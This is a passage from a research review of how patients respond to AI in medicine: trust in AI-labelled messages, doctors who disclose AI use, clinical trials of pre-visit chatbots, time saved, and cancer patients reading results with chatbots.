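| ChatGPT | Doctor | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Doctor | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Separating who wrote a reply from how it was labelled largely resolves the contradiction. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.82 points higher for trust than doctors' replies with the same label, and labelling any reply as a chatbot's lowered trust by 0.36 points. The two effects were additive. People trusted ChatGPT's replies most when they thought a doctor had written them, but even when replies were correctly labelled, they trusted ChatGPT's (3.58) more than doctors' (3.12).

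The comparison favors ChatGPT because the doctors were replying on a forum, and trained coders found their replies much more rushed. A doctor with time to write a careful message might produce one almost as good as ChatGPT's, and people's preference could then depend on the label.

The measured effect of the label may also be slightly inaccurate. Ruben and colleagues kept only people who passed several checks, including correctly saying who had supposedly written the reply. That left 978 people who had been told it was a doctor but only 476 told it was a chatbot. If the groups started out equal, the researchers lost far more people from the chatbot groups. Those who remained had noticed the label, whereas many patients would skim past a line at the bottom of a message.

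### A refill, a side effect and possible cancer

Advice about quitting smoking or acid reflux is very different from bad news. In the most relevant experiment, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) varied the seriousness of the patient's message as well as the author and label of the reply. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Over three weeks, each member could read up to three exchanges in which a patient wrote about a prescription refill, a side effect, or a scan that showed a possible cancer. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, which was labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by an AI, or left unlabeled. Some labels were deliberately false.

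Respondents preferred the AI's text, which raised satisfaction by 0.30 points on a five-point scale and the feeling of being cared for by 0.43. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. A human label did no better than no label, probably because people assume a person wrote to them unless told otherwise.

Cavalier and colleagues found no significant difference between how much people minded the AI label for a refill and for possible cancer, though they had expected people to mind it less for a refill. This looks like the earlier example with invented trust scores, where the loss was equal.

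But the study was too small to establish that the losses are equal. A rough calculation from its published margin of error suggests that it could easily have missed a loss 0.2 points larger for cancer than for a refill. That difference would be larger than the average loss itself. Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. They measured satisfaction, usefulness and feeling cared for, but not trust.

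Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, came closer to measuring trust and also found lower ratings for AI. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults advice that supposedly came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained for health care, or ChatGPT. One patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and another asked whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The gap between the nurse and the AI sources didn't differ significantly between the two questions (p = .48).

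Describing the AI as a specially trained nurse did not raise its ratings above ChatGPT's. The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. People rated advice about chest discomfort 0.48 points less credible when it went against common sense than when it agreed with it. In this case, the surprising advice was that a heart attack was unlikely and the patient should treat acid reflux. The difference was 0.20 points for advice about eggs. Patients who expect a serious diagnosis may find reassurance hard to believe, whoever gives it.

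Neither experiment covers the moment when a patient learns bad news. The Duke patient already knew about the scan result, and the reply had to address worry about a possible cancer, not announce a confirmed one. The patient with chest discomfort had to decide whether to go to hospital. Respondents only imagined these situations, and they might have cared more about the label if the scan had been theirs.

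These results also differ from what people say about choosing whom to consult. In the survey by Miles and colleagues, people were less willing to use a chatbot for severe problems than for mild ones. In the label experiments, people judged only the words of a reply they had already received. The seriousness of a problem may affect whom people want to hear from more than how they judge a reply. A hospital therefore can't use the Duke result to argue that patients wouldn't mind learning about cancer from software.

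Cavalier and colleagues suggest that in 2023 patients hadn't yet decided which uses of AI they found acceptable. By 2026, respondents to the Pew survey distinguished sharply between tasks, so this explanation now looks weaker. Unfamiliarity also doesn't easily explain Landrum and colleagues' null result from 2025, since about seven in ten of their participants had at least tried generative AI.

### Doctors who say they use AI

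A label can also affect how people see the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Reis, Reis and Kunde, 1,276 US adults rated made-up advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

| Advertisement | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
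|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Ratings of doctors' trustworthiness fell by 0.22 to 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Administrative AI lowered the score almost as much as AI that helps choose treatments, which is odd because software that handles paperwork shouldn't make a doctor less trustworthy. People may have been reacting to the word "AI", or wondering why a family doctor would advertise using it.

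In a later experiment, Reis, Choi and colleagues named this effect the "AI-use penalty" (*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, October 1, 2026). Their 1,030 US participants saw advertisements for doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never did. Participants saw the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book with these doctors or follow their treatment plans, and would travel less far, pay less and wait fewer days to see them.

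These differences were larger than in the 2025 experiment, at roughly 0.4 to 0.55 standard deviations for warmth, competence and willingness to book. But the 2025 comparison advertisements didn't mention AI, while the new ones said the doctor never used it, and some people probably count that in the doctor's favour.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, included both comparisons. In June 2024, they described a "Doctor M" of average experience to 1,762 Americans and asked how likely they would be to seek help from this doctor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.63 when it said that the doctor used none, 0.34 for moderate use and about 0.30 for extensive use. Saying that the doctor used no AI, rather than not mentioning AI, therefore accounts for nearly half of the gap between no AI and moderate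 AI. Trust in the doctor followed the same broad pattern.

The fall was large even compared with the description that didn't mention AI. Chen and Cui gave ChatGPT as the example of what the doctor used to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments. Many people would picture a doctor typing their symptoms into a website they could use themselves at home. The description also contained almost nothing apart from the AI, so people had little else to judge by.

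The penalty in the 2026 experiment was larger among people under 45. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, but the result fits the Pew survey, in which young adults were the least comfortable with a doctor who used AI. Chen and Cui found no difference by age, so it's too early to expect resistance to grow as today's young people become patients.

Clinicians also judge colleagues less favorably for using AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism* describes a Johns Hopkins experiment in which 276 clinicians rated colleagues who relied mainly on AI as less skilled. Ratings were better for colleagues who used AI only to verify a decision, but best for those who avoided it.

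### What the AI does, and when the doctor looks

Patients, too, seem to care whether a doctor relies on AI or checks with it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 489 and 570 people in Germany. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor, from a routine screening to a detached retina. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in the images of the eye, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed.

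In the first experiment, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly (5.62 and 5.42). In the second experiment, the researchers also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. People trusted the diagnostic AI less only when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together, not when the doctor had formed an opinion first.

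In their written comments, participants worried that a wrong AI suggestion would sway the doctor. That worry is sensible, and a doctor can address it with little effort by assessing the case before seeing the AI's suggestion and telling the patient so. It may also explain why a bare label such as "with AI support" does badly, since patients can't tell from it whether the doctor thought independently.

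But looking first creates another risk, because the AI may disagree with the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who then consulted an AI for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed with the doctor's recommendation, but saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when it disagreed.

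Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a human. More than half of the participants found it human-like, according to MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors*, but many others may not have, and they would have seen one machine consulting another. Everyday stress is also a mild subject. A patient with a grave diagnosis might take the AI's disagreement as a reason to hope, and the doctor would then have to argue against the AI as well as break the news.

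### How much the label matters in practice

Estimates of how far ratings fall vary with what people were judging. This table shows the falls on five-point scales, with Chen and Cui's result converted from a scale of 0 to 1.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | AI label or human label on a message | Satisfaction | 0.13 |
| Reis and colleagues, 2025 | Doctor who uses AI or no mention of it | Trustworthiness | 0.22 to 0.27 |
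| Landrum and colleagues | AI source or nurse | Credibility | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| Ruben and colleagues | Chatbot label or doctor label on a reply | Trust | 0.36 |
| Chen and Cui | Doctor who makes moderate use of AI or no mention of it | Intention to seek help | 0.64 |

An AI label slightly lowers people's satisfaction with a single message. At Duke, 78% of respondents were satisfied with messages that had an AI label, compared with 82% for those that had a human label. Better writing could more than make up for that difference. The label has a larger effect when people are choosing a doctor, and a practice that advertises its AI could lose patients to one that doesn't.

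A small average drop in ratings matters little for a message about a refill, but it can matter after bad news. If four more people in a hundred doubt a message telling them to have a biopsy, one of them might put it off. These experiments can't show whether that would happen, because the participants weren't ill and had no real advice to follow.

Real patients who know their doctor seem more relaxed about AI, at least when it only takes notes. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* reports survey answers from 2,202 Stanford patients after a visit in which the clinician used a scribe. Of these patients, 73.6% wanted the clinician to use it again and 18.9% didn't. Patients who dislike AI may have refused the scribe or ignored the survey, and about 60% of respondents were 70 or older. Still, the responses were much more favorable than those to the advertisements, where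 even administrative AI made a doctor look worse. Patients who have just spent twenty minutes with a doctor can judge the doctor by the visit, which is much better evidence than a line about software.

Most patients probably never see a label. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, points out that far more physicians say they use AI than patients say it has ever been used in their care. Some physicians may not know when AI is used either, since 9% weren't sure which uses of AI their practice had adopted.

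Messages drafted by AI and edited by a clinician can be hard to label accurately. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live trials used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. In one trial covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, clinicians used about 20% of the drafts. Both "AI wrote this message" and "your doctor wrote this message" would be wrong for many of the edited messages.

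When Cavalier and colleagues asked people to rank five ways of disclosing AI use, the favourite was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." A third of respondents put it first, and the researchers said Duke was adopting it. They credit its brevity, but it also names the doctor as the author and avoids the words "artificial intelligence". It may be popular because it says what patients would like to hear. If the AI wrote most of the message and the doctor changed a few words, this disclosure is misleading.

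Leaving out the AI label would avoid the small drop in ratings it causes, but only until the patient finds out. In these experiments, people who got a label saw it with the message, and nobody learned weeks later that AI had written it. Finding out later could do more damage than the label, because the patient would then have reason to doubt the doctor's honesty as well as the message.

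## Chatbots in working clinics: time saved and patients' trust

In 2025, 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston described their symptoms to AMIE, an AI system Google built on its Gemini models, before they saw the doctor. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Unlike the people in the label experiments, these patients had appointments to prepare for. They had booked urgent care visits for problems such as back pain and rashes.

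Each patient exchanged typed messages with AMIE on a computer up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the symptoms, summarised the answers so that the patient could correct any errors, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

A physician watched every chat live on the patient's shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was in danger, if the AI badly upset the patient, if its advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 chats met any of these criteria. Supervisors spoke up three times, once to check for signs of an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

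This is encouraging, but with zero stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The patients also knew a doctor was watching, so they may have tested the system less than they would have alone.

### Better attitudes, but limited trust

Patients rated their agreement with general statements about AI, such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous", before the chat, after it and again after seeing the doctor. Their attitudes improved after the chat and remained better after the visit. But the study had no comparison group, so the improvement may not be due entirely to AMIE. Just before the second survey, the supervising physician talked with each patient and corrected any errors, which could also have improved their attitudes. The patients were also volunteers, who were paid $25 at first and later $50.

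Fewer than half of the patients agreed that AMIE was honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. Few disagreed, so many seem to have withheld judgement. Most would still be happy to use it again, which suggests that real patients, like many people in the surveys, can accept a chatbot they don't yet trust.

Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's empathy higher than the patients did. This is a reason to be careful with the blind comparisons of written replies, because the raters in those studies were not the patients either.

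The researchers surveyed the treating clinicians only after the visits, so they can't tell whether the clinicians' attitudes changed. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of the 60 they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they found the material helpful in 75% of cases, trusted its information in 64%, and thought in 57% that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Clinicians who liked AMIE may have been more likely to return the survey.

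### A doctor who joins at the end

An earlier trial in France did have a comparison group. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Medical AI*, tested an assistant called Mo at Alan, a health insurer whose members can message a doctor through its app. Over three weeks in autumn 2024, the app offered Mo to a random half of eligible patients, who were told that Mo was an AI and could wait for a doctor instead. Of those who answered the offer, 81% chose Mo.

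A doctor had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could hide a message and take over. When Mo finished, the doctor joined the chat, confirmed or added to the advice, and answered any remaining questions.

| Patients' rating | Offered Mo | Doctor only |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Trust in the information | No significant difference | |
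| Feeling heard and understood | No significant difference | |

In the label experiments, telling people that an AI had written a message lowered trust. At Alan, patients who knew they were dealing with an AI trusted the information about as much as patients who dealt only with a doctor, most likely because a doctor had just endorsed it. Adding a doctor to the label made little difference in the vignettes, but Mo's patients heard from the doctor directly in the chat, which is much more convincing than a label.

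Both groups were typing, which also made the comparison fair in that important respect. But it included patients who declined Mo, which would dilute any effect on trust, good or bad. Most of the questions were ones that patients felt comfortable sending to an insurer's app. Alan ran the trial, and its own doctors judged 95% of Mo's conversations good or excellent.

### Advice that only the patient receives

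Doctors working with AMIE and Mo could see what the chatbots had told patients. Most people who consult a chatbot before an appointment do so on their own. A much larger experiment, which randomised access to a chatbot at a public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025, suggests that using one alone has different effects (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Directional AI Advice*).

The researchers first divided 179 doctors into two groups. In the larger group, a random half of the online appointments came with a link to the chatbot. Patients of the remaining doctors never got a link, so the researchers could check whether doctors in the larger group changed how they treated all their patients, and found that they didn't. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits, and patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link.

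The chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without a warning 95% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Chen and colleagues think the developers' fear of liability explains this, because a harmful drug recommendation could get a company sued and an unnecessary test probably wouldn't. Caution about drugs is also reasonable when nobody has examined the patient. Their best argument against that medical explanation is that six other models varied widely in how cautious they were about medicines, although the medical evidence was the same for all of them.

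Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction as the advice. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending didn't change significantly. The shift came mainly from doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere.

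If only the patients who used the chatbot were affected, it cut their prescriptions by 27 points. That is surprisingly large for chats that averaged little more than one question and one answer. The hospital's message urging patients to try the chatbot may have influenced some who never opened it, in which case using the chatbot had a smaller effect.

Patients with access came to their appointments, bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as the others. But they were less positive about the visit:

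| Survey answer | Offered the chatbot | Not offered it, same doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with the visit | 83.3% | About 86% |
| Intend to follow the advice fully | 84.5% | About 90% |

Only 13% of patients answered this survey, and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot. The difference in intention to comply is suspiciously large. If 17% of the respondents had used the chatbot and it affected nobody else, their intention to comply would have had to fall by about 32 points to produce it. Chance or differences in who answered probably account for some of the difference. But the doctors also reported less compliance, even though they found these patients clearer about their symptoms and easier to talk to.

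One possible explanation is that the chatbot raised patients' expectations. Someone who arrives with a list of tests to ask about may be disappointed if the doctor hasn't seen the list and has nine minutes, the average at this hospital. The doctors didn't know about the experiment and received no report from the chatbot. Of the chatbot users who answered the survey, 84% called it very helpful. So patients may have seen the doctor as less of an authority without trusting the chatbot any less.

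### Minutes saved

In the surveys, people who thought digital consultations were efficient were more likely to prefer them. Some clinical studies also measure only impressions of efficiency. The Boston patients said after the visit whether it had felt more efficient than it would have been without AI, but the researchers didn't include visit length among their outcomes.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, likewise asked 802 US adults how ready they felt. Patients felt prepared after 74% of the rated conversations with Google's preparation chatbot, compared with 57% for a plain chatbot built on the same model. That is good evidence for giving the chatbot structured steps. It doesn't show that either chatbot is better than none, or that prepared patients need less of the doctor's time.

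Three randomised trials measured doctors' time. The largest, Tao, Zhou and colleagues' *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), followed 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. Some used a chatbot called PreA on a phone, alone or with a helper, before seeing a specialist, and the rest saw the specialist as usual. PreA took a history and gave the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests.

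*Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* describes a trial with 86 patients, half of whom got information about their scan from a chatbot before a doctor spoke to them. *Using artificial intelligence to reduce queuing time and improve satisfaction* (2022) describes the oldest of the three trials, which took place at a children's hospital in Shanghai before the current kind of chatbot existed.

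| Trial | Minutes with the doctor, AI or usual care | Minutes waiting, AI or usual care | Patients' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreA, used alone (averages) | 3.14 or 4.41 | Not given for these groups | Satisfaction 3.99 or 3.41 out of 5 |
| CT scan (medians) | 2.0 or 3.25 | Not given | Concerns eased 6.46 or 8.30 out of 10 |
| Shanghai (medians) | 0.35 or 2.68 | 8.8 or 21.8 | Satisfaction 17.5% higher with AI |

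PreA cut the average visit by 1.27 minutes, or 29%. Patients who used it alone also found communication with the specialist easier and thought the specialist paid more attention to them. They knew which group they were in, which may have raised their ratings. Having a helper made no significant difference to visit length or patients' ratings.

The Shanghai result is less encouraging. The median consultation lasted 0.35 minutes, or 21 seconds, which is barely long enough for a parent to ask a question. Parents were more satisfied, but they also spent 70 minutes less at the hospital, which probably mattered more to many of them than the conversation.

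The CT trial comes closest to testing reassurance. Patients found the chatbot's information about as clear as the doctor's, but the doctor was significantly better at easing their concerns. The trial tested this before a scan, when most patients have had no bad news yet, and the difference could well be larger afterwards.

Shorter visits also don't prove that the doctor dealt with the right problem. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* that studies of AI history-taking haven't shown whether it helps clinicians identify patients' main concerns more accurately. They also describe a much simpler way to find hidden concerns. In a study of 20 family doctors, fewer concerns went unaddressed when the doctors asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss, and visits didn't get longer.

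### Who gets the time

In the PreA trial, the chatbot saved doctors time but made visits longer for patients. Patients who used it spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot and 3.1 with the specialist, or 6.6 minutes in all, compared with 4.4 for patients who saw only the specialist. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's report than the usual one, which gave only age and sex, so their net saving was about 1.09 minutes per patient.

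The hospitals seem to have used the time saved to see more people. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, while similar doctors outside it saw 24.8. Their patients waited about as long, at 33.5 minutes compared with 34.7. This comparison wasn't randomised, and the doctors who took part may already have been faster. But if PreA caused the difference, it mainly benefited the extra patients, who might otherwise have waited for another day.

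Seeing more patients could be the best use of the time saved in an overcrowded hospital, though it isn't what people usually mean when they say AI will give doctors more time to care. Tao and colleagues suggest that chatbots can free clinicians for more meaningful conversations, but doctors in their trial had shorter conversations with more patients. Only 54% of the doctors thought PreA reduced their workload, perhaps because they soon spent the time saved on another patient.

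Supervising a chatbot can take up all the time it saves doctors. A doctor sat through every AMIE chat, so the Boston study must have used more doctors' time than ordinary care. Mo's doctors had to read every message and then join the conversation. PreA avoided this extra work because the specialist saw the patient straight after the chat and could check the report with the patient in the room. That arrangement works for a chatbot that takes a history before a visit, but not for one that gives a patient advice at home.

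Patients may also prefer to answer a chatbot's questions at the clinic than at home. For *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots*, Haug, Currle and Weber (2026) surveyed about 1,000 German adults under 75 in November 2024 and another 1,000 a year later. On a five-point scale, their intention to use a chatbot for history-taking averaged 3.59 at the doctor's practice and 3.50 at home in the first survey, and 3.56 and 3.45 in the second.

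The difference is only about a tenth of a point, and people were fairly willing in both places. Expecting the chatbot to be useful was the strongest predictor of wanting to use it. The survey was online, so it probably missed some of the people who would struggle most with a chatbot. In 2024, 63% of the respondents had never entered their own medical history on a device at a doctor's practice, so most were imagining the experience.

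Having patients use the chatbot in the waiting room is also practical, because it fills time they would otherwise waste rather than taking up their free time at home. But a worried patient may want more privacy than a waiting room allows.

### How many longer conversations the time would pay for

If a doctor sees 25 patients a day and each uses a chatbot that saves the doctor 1.09 minutes, as PreA did, the doctor gains about 27 minutes a day. If a bad-news conversation needs 20 minutes more than an ordinary appointment allows (an assumption, not a measured figure), the time saved would be enough for one such conversation a day, with about seven minutes left over.

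The time saved depends heavily on how many patients use the chatbot and how long visits were without it. If only 17% use it, as in Sichuan, the doctor saves less than five minutes a day. *Does an app make patients happy?* reports an average of 7.6 minutes for German primary care visits, which is longer than visits in the PreA trial. The last row below assumes that a chatbot would shorten German visits by the same 29%, which nobody has shown.

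| Assumption | Minutes saved per day | Longer bad-news conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 patients use the chatbot | 27 | 1 a day |
| 17% use it | 5 | 1 every four days |
| All use it, and visits normally last 7.6 minutes | 50 | 2 a day |

If a doctor had to spend more than about 65 seconds supervising each chat, the saving in the first row would disappear.

The saved minutes also come one at a time through the day, and a doctor can't comfort someone in 25 separate minutes. To use them for bad news, a clinic would have to book fewer routine patients and keep a slot free. Otherwise, a busy clinic will be under pressure to fill the 27 minutes with more visits, about eight at the length in the PreA trial. The doctor who saves the time also may not be the one who needs it. A family doctor's spare half hour doesn't help an oncologist unless the health system moves money or staff between them.

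### The consultations they left out

These studies excluded many of the conversations in which trust matters most.

| Study | Patients or conversations excluded |
|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues (AMIE) | Emergencies, mental health problems, known pregnancy, more than one main complaint |
| Tan and colleagues | Known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections, pregnancy |
| Tao and colleagues (PreA) | Psychological disorders, and medical problems judged unsuitable for a chatbot |
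| Lizée and colleagues (Mo) | Psychological emergencies, and any conversation with an attached document or picture |
| Chen and colleagues | Children, and patients who came without an online appointment |

Most of these exclusions are sensible precautions, but they limit what a hospital can learn from the results. Designers often recommend chatbots for embarrassing subjects, yet Tan and colleagues excluded sexually transmitted infections. Mo's trial excluded anyone who attached a document, so it would have left out a patient who sent in a frightening scan report and asked what it meant.

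None of these studies had an AI tell a patient about a confirmed serious diagnosis. AMIE came closest, because it showed patients a list of possible diagnoses before any doctor had discussed them. Thirteen of the 98 patients in the analysis had skin lesions, rashes or bites, and a list for a changing mole could easily include melanoma. PreA's report also contained suggested diagnoses, and the specialist read it on the patient's phone, so the patient could presumably read it too.

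No patient in Boston became upset enough for a supervisor to stop the chat. This is mildly reassuring about AMIE telling patients about possible diagnoses, at least when it words them tentatively and the patient has an appointment within days. The finding may not apply to confirmed diagnoses, because a patient who reads that a mole might be melanoma can still hope that it isn't until a biopsy confirms it.

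A clinic also can't rely on the reason for booking to keep a chatbot away from difficult subjects. Of the 114 patients who started a chat with AMIE, two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart. One raised pregnancy and the other mental health, both of which the researchers had tried to exclude. A doctor was watching and could step in, but a chatbot working alone would need a way to bring in a person.

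## Reading a cancer result with a chatbot before the doctor calls

Patients are already learning from chatbots at home that they have cancer, though none of the clinics in those trials let a chatbot tell a patient about a confirmed cancer. A 42-year-old woman in Türkiye couldn't understand the medical terms in her first biopsy report, so she uploaded it to a chatbot and asked what it meant. She learned from the answer that she had breast cancer, and only then made an appointment with her doctor.

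Typically, a laboratory or radiologist finishes a report, the hospital's system releases it to an online portal, and the patient opens it before a doctor has called. The patient then pastes the text into a chatbot, or uploads a photo or screenshot, and asks what the words mean. If they mean cancer, the chatbot has to break the bad news while explaining them. OpenAI has since made sharing records easier by adding a dedicated space for them in ChatGPT (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*).

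Reading a cancer result with a chatbot usually skips three steps of SPIKES: Setting, Perception and Invitation. The chatbot can't tell whether the patient is alone, what she expects to hear or how much she wants to know. It could ask, but if she uploads a report and wants an explanation, it will probably just give her one.

### Twenty patients in Antalya

Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed the woman and 19 other patients in July 2026 for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*. All 20 were patients at a hospital cancer clinic in Antalya who had been diagnosed in the previous six months and had used a chatbot since. Their average age was 52. Twelve had breast cancer, and 14 had early-stage disease (stage I or II). Most used ChatGPT.

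The researchers assessed 27 patients and excluded the seven who hadn't used a chatbot. Twenty out of 27 is a high rate of use, but the study covered only one hospital, and more than half of the participants had been to university. The study also can't show how patients in general feel about chatbots, because it excluded everyone who hadn't used one.

Patients mostly used a chatbot between seeing a result and hearing from a doctor, to understand pathology reports, scans and blood tests. One woman found a lump in the evening and asked ChatGPT what the good and bad possibilities were and which department to go to. Once treatment began, patients asked whether headaches, pain or diarrhoea were normal side effects, partly because they didn't want to keep disturbing their doctors.

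The patients liked the speed and found the explanations easy to follow, even though chatbots' medical answers usually score as difficult on readability tests. The patients were comparing the answers with pathology reports, which are much harder to read.

Some patients also felt briefly calmer. A 34-year-old woman described "a preliminary relief" when ChatGPT interpreted her report before her appointment, but said hearing it from her doctor was "a completely different feeling".

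Other patients became frightened when they saw the word "cancer" on the screen or read a list of the worst possibilities that took no account of their own case. Some cried or couldn't sleep. One woman stayed up until morning after reading ChatGPT's answer. Her doctor then comforted her, and she stopped asking ChatGPT or Google about diseases.

The researchers didn't collect the patients' questions or the chatbots' answers, so it isn't clear how often the chatbots misled anyone. A frightening answer may have been correct. Patients complained that the same question could get different answers and that they didn't know where the information came from. Alemdar and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 56 oncology studies in which chatbots' answers were 76.2% accurate overall and 67.4% accurate for diagnosis. Those studies must have tested older models, and explaining a report that already contains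 a diagnosis is easier than diagnosing.

### What they still wanted from the doctor

A 49-year-old man with stomach cancer thought that a machine and a doctor might give him the same answer, but that the machine would give it bluntly while the doctor would prepare him first. SPIKES also recommends preparing patients with a warning, and developers could probably teach a chatbot to give one.

Other things patients valued would be harder to copy. A 41-year-old woman said her doctor could see from her face when she was holding something back, whereas a chatbot answered whatever she typed. Patients also wanted someone who could examine them, knew their history and took responsibility for the decision.

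The oncologist who conducted the interviews was also treating some of the participants, so patients may have been too polite to say that the chatbot had comforted them more than the doctor did. However, the interviewer invited criticism, and other researchers analysed the answers.

Some patients hid their chatbot use from their doctors because they feared seeming disrespectful, which meant the doctors couldn't correct what the patients had read. One man who mentioned it said his doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT check him. Another patient's doctor reacted well and admitted to using AI too. AI use among doctors is probably common, since 77.5% of Turkish oncologists in a survey that Alemdar and colleagues cite used large language models at work.

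### How often patients see the result first

The Antalya study can't show how common this is, but US data at least show how often patients see results before anyone explains them. Since April 2021, US rules against "information blocking" have barred hospitals from interfering with patients' access to their electronic records. Hospitals don't have to publish results unprompted but must respond promptly when a patient asks for them, according to the federal office for health information technology (ONC, 2021). In practice, patients may be able to see a result as soon as their doctor can, and many hospitals now release everything immediately.

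A hospital can't hold back all results for several days so that doctors can check them first, according to separate guidance from ONC (2021). A doctor can withhold a particular patient's result to reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety, but not just to avoid upsetting the patient. Hospitals can probably delay a result if the patient asks them to, as ONC (2022) clarified.

These rules still stand. A federal regulation in October 2026 put off decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). However, laws in Texas and Kentucky delay some sensitive results (Reed Smith, *The rise and withdrawal of the requestor preferences exception*).

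*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) analysed a national survey from 2024. Of 6,045 adults with recent test results, 58% had seen results in a portal before hearing from a clinician. Only 28% remembered anyone offering them a choice about this.

Among those who looked first, 66% thought they had understood the results well or very well, while 89% of patients said clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. The third who did not think they had understood their results well have a reason to ask a chatbot.

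### Most patients want results immediately

Two large surveys asked patients how they felt after looking at their test results. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed patients and carers at four US medical centres in 2022. The newest figures come from *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in late 2025 and used their records to confirm that they had opened their results.

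| | Steitz and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 8,139 | 13,898 |
| More worried after looking | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Effect of an abnormal result | Much more likely to be more worried | No significant difference |
| Want immediate access | 95.7% | Not asked |
| Plan to look immediately next time | Not asked | 88.3% |

Even among people with abnormal results, 95.3% in the 2022 survey wanted to keep getting results immediately. *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, worry increased for 16.5% of people with abnormal results and 5.0% of those with normal ones. The gap is large, but the exact percentages are doubtful because the two groups add up to more people than took the survey.

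The Vanderbilt survey probably found no such gap because it defined "abnormal" differently. Steitz and colleagues used patients' own view of whether their results were normal, while Suresh and colleagues used the medical record. According to the record, 68% of the Vanderbilt patients had at least one abnormal result within 45 days. Many of these were probably slightly high or low values that the patients already expected.

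Patients who had a test that could diagnose cancer were more likely to become more anxious after looking at their results (odds ratio 1.55). That would raise a typical risk of 4.6% to about 7%. But many of these patients presumably found out that they didn't have cancer, so the increase could be much larger among those who did have it.

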